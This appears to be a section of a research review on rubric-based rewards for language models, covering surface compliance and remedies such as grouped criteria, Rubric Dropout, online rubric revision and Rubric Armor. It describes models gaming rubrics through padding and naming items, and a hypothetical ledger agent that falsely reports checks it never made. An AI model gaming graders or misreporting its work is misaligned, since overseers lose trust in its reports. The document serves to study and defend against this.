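The researchers acknowledge that the link between presence criteria and worse answers is only a correlation. They followed the same questions through training and found that answers meeting more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). But the share of claims that were wrong had almost no relation to how many presence criteria an answer met (−0.01). So the longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims.

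Presence criteria aren't necessarily superficial, either. About half of the total weight was for stating specific facts, such as how blood volume changes during pregnancy. A model that learns to include such facts has improved in a useful way. The problem may be that nothing discouraged it from also adding weaker material.

The comparison without rubrics is also limited, because the judges were language models and did have a short general rubric with anchors for each quality. For factual correctness, an answer with one or two minor errors got a 5, and one with three or four errors got a 3. An answer with 1 error in 10 claims would therefore score two points higher than one with 3 errors in 30, even though their error rates are equal.

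The judges were also instructed to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a short, accurate answer, so the panel's preference for the original model partly reflects these instructions. The instructions may well be right, since each false statement in an answer can harm a patient. But no doctors compared the two models' answers, so we don't know whether they would prefer the original as often. The researchers had checked the panel against human experts only on whether answers met particular criteria.

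The trained model's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 on the study's own questions. Presence criteria also have less weight in HealthBench (76.1%), which the researchers suggest fits the smaller effects. But the balance of HealthBench's criteria can't explain why quality fell less, because the model was trained on the study's own rubrics and the judges who rated overall quality didn't see HealthBench's. A difference between the two sets of questions is a more likely explanation, especially since the model's answers to HealthBench questions grew by a smaller factor (1.7 times).

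The researchers also trained each configuration only once, so another run with different random choices might end differently. Results from the larger models support the finding about the weak judge, but for those models, the researchers don't report comparisons without rubrics. All of these models are small by current standards. They also answered questions instead of using tools to produce files, so the results apply to agents' work only by analogy.

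A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with the same questions and judge, but give absence criteria much more weight for one copy. Doctors who hadn't seen the rubrics could then compare the answers. If only the copy with the original weights became wordier and less accurate, the balance of the criteria would be the likely cause. The researchers mention changing the weights as a natural next step, but they haven't tried it.

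## Rubric designs that make surface compliance pay less

Besides changing the weights, rubric authors can reword criteria so that they are harder to meet without doing the work, or combine points so that easy ones can't make up for failing an essential criterion. People who train models can also hide some criteria at each training step or revise them as new shortcuts appear. Most tests of these methods involve training small models to answer questions, so some of the results don't apply to someone who grades an agent's work once.

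### Rewriting weak criteria

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, had GPT-4.1 write rubrics following a list of rules. One rule is to split any criterion that contains two requirements, so that a judge can't give full credit for meeting only one. Another, like the rule in *GIM*, is to state the required claim instead of its topic. These rules are sensible, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

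In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) recommend that rubrics describe the required act ("asks for the patient's location") instead of the topic ("considers the patient's location"). In their example, a patient with a stent asked how often to have check-ups and whether this varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived, but the judge gave credit to a reply that only remarked that guidelines differ between regions.

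Another test measured how much judges depend on the required content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers to remove everything that a particular criterion required, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the edit, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. These rates may be somewhat too high, since GPT-5.5 could have left some of the required content.

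Fan and Yoon address this by having the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts. B's claim to have checked every entry might score 1 for satisfaction and 1 for presence, but it scores 0 for support once the judge reads the trace. When Fan and Yoon removed these checks, results fell by 1.22 points on a set of hard HealthBench questions and by 2.59 on questions about dental X-rays. They trained each version only once, so these differences could be due to chance.

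The ledger task shows what rewriting can do. Suppose a rubric has three yes/no criteria worth one point each:

| Weak criterion | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent corrects errors and explains its changes. | It combines two requirements, and a few corrections are enough. | +1 for each of the 12 errors that now matches its receipt; +3 if the memo gives the old and new amount of every changed entry |
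| The memo discusses how the agent checked the ledger. | It names a topic, so a false statement can earn the point. | +3 if the memo states which entries the agent compared with receipts; −6 if the trace doesn't show a comparison that the memo reports |
| The ledger and memo are in good order. | It is too vague to identify damage or padding. | −2 for each correct entry that the agent altered; −1 if the memo has a paragraph unrelated to the corrections |

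For each verdict, the grader must also note the receipt, entry or step in the trace that supports it.

Suppose all three outputs look tidy, but the memos differ. A's terse memo lists the old and new amounts but explains nothing and mentions no checks. B's memo lists the old and new amounts for its four changes, explains the changes well, and adds a paragraph about the value of good bookkeeping. C's memo covers all 15 of its changes and correctly lists the entries it compared with receipts.

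| Output | Weak rubric | Errors corrected | Memo content | Penalties | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 14/18 |
| B | 3/3 | 4 | 6 | −7 | 3/18 |
| C | 3/3 | 12 | 6 | −6 | 12/18 |

B drops from joint first to last. The order of A and C still depends on the penalty for damage. C would lead A by 15 to 14 if the rubric deducted only one point for each altered entry.

The size of a penalty matters because graders miss some faults. B's false claim earns 3 points but loses 6 if the grader notices it. If graders notice such claims less than half of the time, an agent gains on average by making them. A larger penalty would discourage false claims even when graders often miss them, but it would also take more points from an honest agent that a grader wrongly accused. Penalties for padding carry a similar risk, because readers may disagree about whether a passage is padding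 or useful context.

### Making essential criteria hold together

Splitting criteria makes verdicts easier, but it also gives an agent more easy points to collect, as when B's eight memo points beat A's total of seven. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes putting related criteria into groups and giving credit for a group only if all of its criteria hold:

group value = product of the values of its criteria

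score = sum of (group weight × group value) ÷ sum of the group weights

A criterion's value is 1 if the work meets a requirement or avoids a fault, and 0 otherwise. A group's weight is the sum of the absolute values of its criteria's weights. In the example with eight memo items, suppose accuracy and the four items about the corrections form a group worth 7 points, and the four items about layout form a group worth 4. If A's four memo points all concern the corrections, A now scores 7 out of 11 and B scores 4.

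The argument for grouping is that a plain sum doesn't account for the effort each point takes. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as the right decision about whether a patient needs emergency care. A model can add the reminder to almost any answer, so its score can rise in training without any improvement on the harder decision.

Grouping two criteria, so that a model earns points only when it meets both, gives a larger reward for improving on the one it meets less often. Suppose a model leaves an accurate ledger 20% of the time and gives its memo a title 50% of the time, independently, and the two criteria have equal weight. If they are scored separately, raising either rate by 10 percentage points adds 5 points to the average score out of 100. If they are grouped, the average score is 100 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 points. Raising the title rate to 60% increases it to 12, while raising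 the accuracy rate to 30% increases it to 15. The larger reward for accuracy doesn't guarantee that training will improve it.

Before any training, the researchers tested the incentive for surface compliance by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescoring them. They compared a plain sum of the criteria, the same criteria in groups, and a method called ProRubric. In ProRubric, a language model rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit.

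| Edit to the answer | Plain sum | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping removed the reward for merely naming things, and ProRubric lowered scores for the needless test. But deleting the key advice barely lowered scores under grouping, probably because many answers had already failed that group and had no points left to lose in it.

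The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with each reward. In the table, "Coverage" is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case. "Appropriateness" is the score on physicians' shared criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training did not use the shared criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the answers on both sets of criteria, and the results for trained models are averages over three runs.

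| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Plain sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Plain sum, with critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
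| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the appropriateness lost under the plain sum, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. The grouped criteria had the same wording, so the gain from grouping is good evidence that the combining rule matters. Changing the weights didn't help, but it wasn't a strong test of heavier penalties because only 2.6% of the criteria became penalties.

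Strict gates don't seem essential. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well, and so did having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score, a method *Rubrics as Rewards* had also used. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. A model trained to imitate sample answers scored higher on appropriateness, at 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Each sample answer had the highest rubric score of six candidates, so using a rubric to choose among finished answers may be safer than training a model to maximize its rubric score. But a larger model trained by imitation lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science questions.

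The results also varied by subject. On a separate measure of appropriateness, training with a plain sum lowered scores in medicine, science and dialogue but raised them by 16.0 points in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria helped only a little. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 in the other subjects, so the small gain could be due to either the subject or the shorter rubrics.

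### When a gate is too harsh

A gate makes the judge's errors add up, because one wrongly failed criterion fails the whole group. If a judge recognises a met criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, faultless work passes a group of three criteria 86% of the time, but a group of ten only 60% of the time. Even the judge that Poeltl and colleagues used, which wrongly marked 1.82% of satisfied criteria as unmet, would fail about 31% of faultless spreadsheets if 20 criteria all had to hold. Their pass rule avoids this by allowing a few failures.

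A gate can also be too harsh even when every verdict is right. If all 12 errors must be corrected, agent A gets the same score for fixing 11 as an agent that fixed none. The ledger's owner would probably prefer agent A's work, so graded levels make more sense here.

Harsh gates can leave a model with little to learn from in training. The usual procedure compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the set's average. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group, every answer got the same score in about two-thirds of these sets, so those sets had no above-average answers to reinforce.

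It seems best to make a requirement a gate only if failing it makes the rest of the work nearly worthless and the grader can check it reliably. Exact figures in a spreadsheet are good candidates, because a program can check them. If an LLM judge decides whether work passes a gate, a person should recheck the failures before anyone rejects the work.

### Rubric Dropout

If the same criteria earn points at every step of training, a model can keep using the same shortcut. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random subset of the criteria out of the score at each step, so shortcuts earn points less reliably. The same criteria are dropped for all answers to a prompt, which keeps their scores comparable, and at least three criteria always remain. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

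Suppose one answer beats the others by 4 points on a single criterion, while another beats them by 1 point on each of four criteria. Hiding each criterion half the time reduces both leads to 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is always 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3, so the reward for being better in several ways is steadier. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

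In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini served as the judge while Qwen3-8B was trained. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, graded Qwen3-8B's answers to a separate set of questions. In medicine, the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

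| Share of criteria hidden | Medicine: best score | Medicine: late average | Science: best score | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

These are the stronger judge's scores, and the late averages cover steps 400 to 600. Dropout mostly slowed the later decline and barely raised the best score in medicine. A team that can check with a stronger judge and stop training at the peak would therefore get much of the benefit without dropout. Even with half the criteria hidden, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600.

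In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower late average than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the whole task. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers gave an even lower late average of 27.0. Each setting had only one run, so small differences between hiding 30% and 50% mean little.

Dropout, which hides criteria at random, is less effective when some criteria are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Hiding similar criteria together improved scores from the stronger judge in both subjects at every model size.

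Dropout has no obvious use in one-off grading, because the agent has already finished its work and can't learn from changes in the criteria. Grading it on a random subset of them would only add noise. Yang and colleagues always evaluate with the full rubric.

### Revising the rubric in response to the work

Rubric writers often notice a missing criterion only when they see work that exploits the gap. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for such gaps during training. At each step, a language model compares answers from the model being trained with answers from an earlier version, writes criteria for differences that the rubric misses, and removes duplicates.

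In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an accurate but irrelevant detail about solubility. Both get full marks, although only the first addition helps the user. New criteria can reward the useful addition or discourage the padding. One theme that emerged in training was avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration".

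The trained model won 46.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, with fixed human-written rubrics and 55.0% with new criteria added during training. Adjusting for answer length shrank this gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, so longer answers may account for much of it. After the same adjustment, the model trained with fixed rubrics did no better than the untrained model (28.0% against 28.2%).

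*Chasing the Tail* focuses on telling the best answers apart. Zhang and colleagues argue mathematically that mistakes in ranking the best answers do the most harm in training, because training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest. Their method takes the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt, uses GPT-4.1 to find a difference between them, and adds or revises criteria to reflect it. For a prompt about a patient with serious symptoms, the new criterion required the answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

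In the ledger task, comparing A with C would be more useful than comparing A with B. B's eight remaining errors are easy to notice, but the difference between A and C could lead an author to add a criterion about damaged entries.

After four rounds of revision using strong answers from varied models, scoring with the rubrics gave the same winner as GPT-4.1 in 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3%. These figures can be below 50% because ties counted as wrong. In medical training, the model's win rate against another model rose from 21.7% to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so the higher win rate partly reflects the trained model learning GPT-4.1's preferences. The model's HealthBench score also rose from 0.300 to 0.351, which is better evidence because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria.

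*MetaRubric* revises the wording of criteria between stages of training and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails. It keeps a revision only if agreement with reference judgements improves and a separate review finds the original requirement intact, to stop the rubric from drifting towards whatever the model already does. By the end, it had revised 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria.

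The final rubric didn't work well on its own. When Fan and Yoon retrained a Qwen3-4B model from the start with it, the model scored 9.04 on the hard HealthBench questions, below both the 10.56 from ordinary training with the original rubric and the 13.02 from the full method. The revisions may therefore suit the model's mistakes at a particular stage of training rather than improve the rubric in general, though each figure comes from a single run.

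In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts in a rubric before training starts. An "attacker" model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, and a second model confirms the fault. A third model revises the rubric until the faulty answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are kept. For example, if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks. The revised rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

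This automates half of Sadler's test for a list of criteria, the search for poor work that does well on every criterion. The researchers tested the revised rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair already labelled as better. Grading with these rubrics identified the better answer in 77.1% of cases, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for rubrics made with the method from *Chasing the Tail*.

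Having the attacker write a complete faulty answer seems to be important. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote full-mark answers without trying to make them bad. The average number of criteria barely changed, so the gain didn't come from longer rubrics. The method takes up to seven rounds of model calls per rubric, and a wrongly identified fault could lead the system to add a bad criterion.

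These methods make agents harder to compare, because a score from last month's rubric may not mean the same thing as one from today's. A team can still learn from new shortcuts by collecting them, revising the rubric once and regrading all earlier work.

### Whether to show the agent the rubric

An agent that hasn't seen the rubric may lose points for leaving out something nobody requested. Showing it the rubric can prevent this, but also lets it write sentences just to collect points. Whether to show a criterion depends on the easiest way to meet it. The easiest way to make an entry match its receipt is to correct the entry, so showing that criterion does little harm. Showing a criterion such as "the memo discusses limitations" is riskier, because a stock paragraph can meet it.

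Keeping a rubric secret may not prevent surface compliance in a model that has trained on similar ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a method that shows a model rubric criteria while it writes some of its training answers. That model's appropriateness ended at 26.7, almost the same as the 26.0 for a model that learned only from the scores. This is indirect evidence about disclosure, because neither model saw a rubric in the final test.

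A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent everything the owner wants, including what will lose it points, but not which details the grader will check. The ledger's owner could tell the agent that every check it reports must appear in the trace, but not which checks the grader will look up. Any hidden criteria should follow from the stated task. For a fair comparison, all systems should receive the same information.

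### A separate overall judgement

A second grader who hasn't seen the rubric can compare the outputs as a whole. If this grader strongly prefers B's output to A's, or prefers work with a low rubric score, someone should find out why. The rubric might be missing a criterion, a verdict might be wrong, or good writing might have distorted the second grader's overall impression.

Overall judgements from models can disagree completely, however. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers from the untrained model with those from the model trained on a plain sum, without showing them a rubric. Leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts, they preferred the untrained model at these rates:

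| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |

The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given more weight to the extra detail than to the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't. An overall judgement is therefore more useful for finding cases to investigate than as a final score.

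A rubric can also include an overall criterion, such as one requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With this criterion, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with a plain sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, without reducing coverage. But some improvement was likely because the criterion was similar to the physicians' criteria used to measure appropriateness.

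The judge also applied the criterion unreliably. It marked 54.0% of the untrained model's answers as failing, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated about half of a sample of those verdicts as unwarranted. Deleting an answer's key sentence raised the failure rate only to 57.1%, while adding terms from the rubric raised it to 81.7%. The criterion seems to have worked mainly by penalising extra material. That penalty can be useful in training, but it would be unfair to a single piece of work that needs the detail.

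### Stronger models as the standard

Most of these studies measure success with another language model, usually one stronger than the training judge. If that model makes the same mistakes as the training judge, it will miss some of the surface compliance. If it just gives higher scores to a different style, it may find a problem that people wouldn't.

Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the stronger judge can't explain why its scores fell while the training judge's rose. That is a good reason to take the decline seriously, but they acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could change as the answers change. Comparisons with people only partly address this concern. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on an index from 0 to 1), but the gap was wider on criteria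 about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) uses tasks with no valid answer to test whether model-written rubrics reward an honest reply or one designed to exploit them. For one set of 45 rubrics, the measured rate of exploitation was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on how the researchers set up the model that checked the results, even though the rubrics, answers and judge's scores stayed the same.

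Tests with known correct answers avoid this problem, although they don't measure padding or clarity:

| Remedy | Test | Ordinary rubric training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRubric, 4B model | Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| ProRubric, 4B model | Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.7% | 43.9% |
| Criteria added during training | Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 36.2% | 38.1% |
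| Criteria added during training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| MetaRubric, 8B model | Questions about medical research (PubMedQA) | 70.0% | 76.8% |

Most of the differences are small. The science test has only 198 questions, so the gain from adding criteria is about four more correct answers. MetaRubric's gain is larger, but another training algorithm reached 76.6% without MetaRubric's changes.

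The paired-answer tests in *Rubric Armor* are the most relevant evidence for one-off grading because they measure how well a rubric distinguishes between finished answers. They cover text answers but not files or traces.
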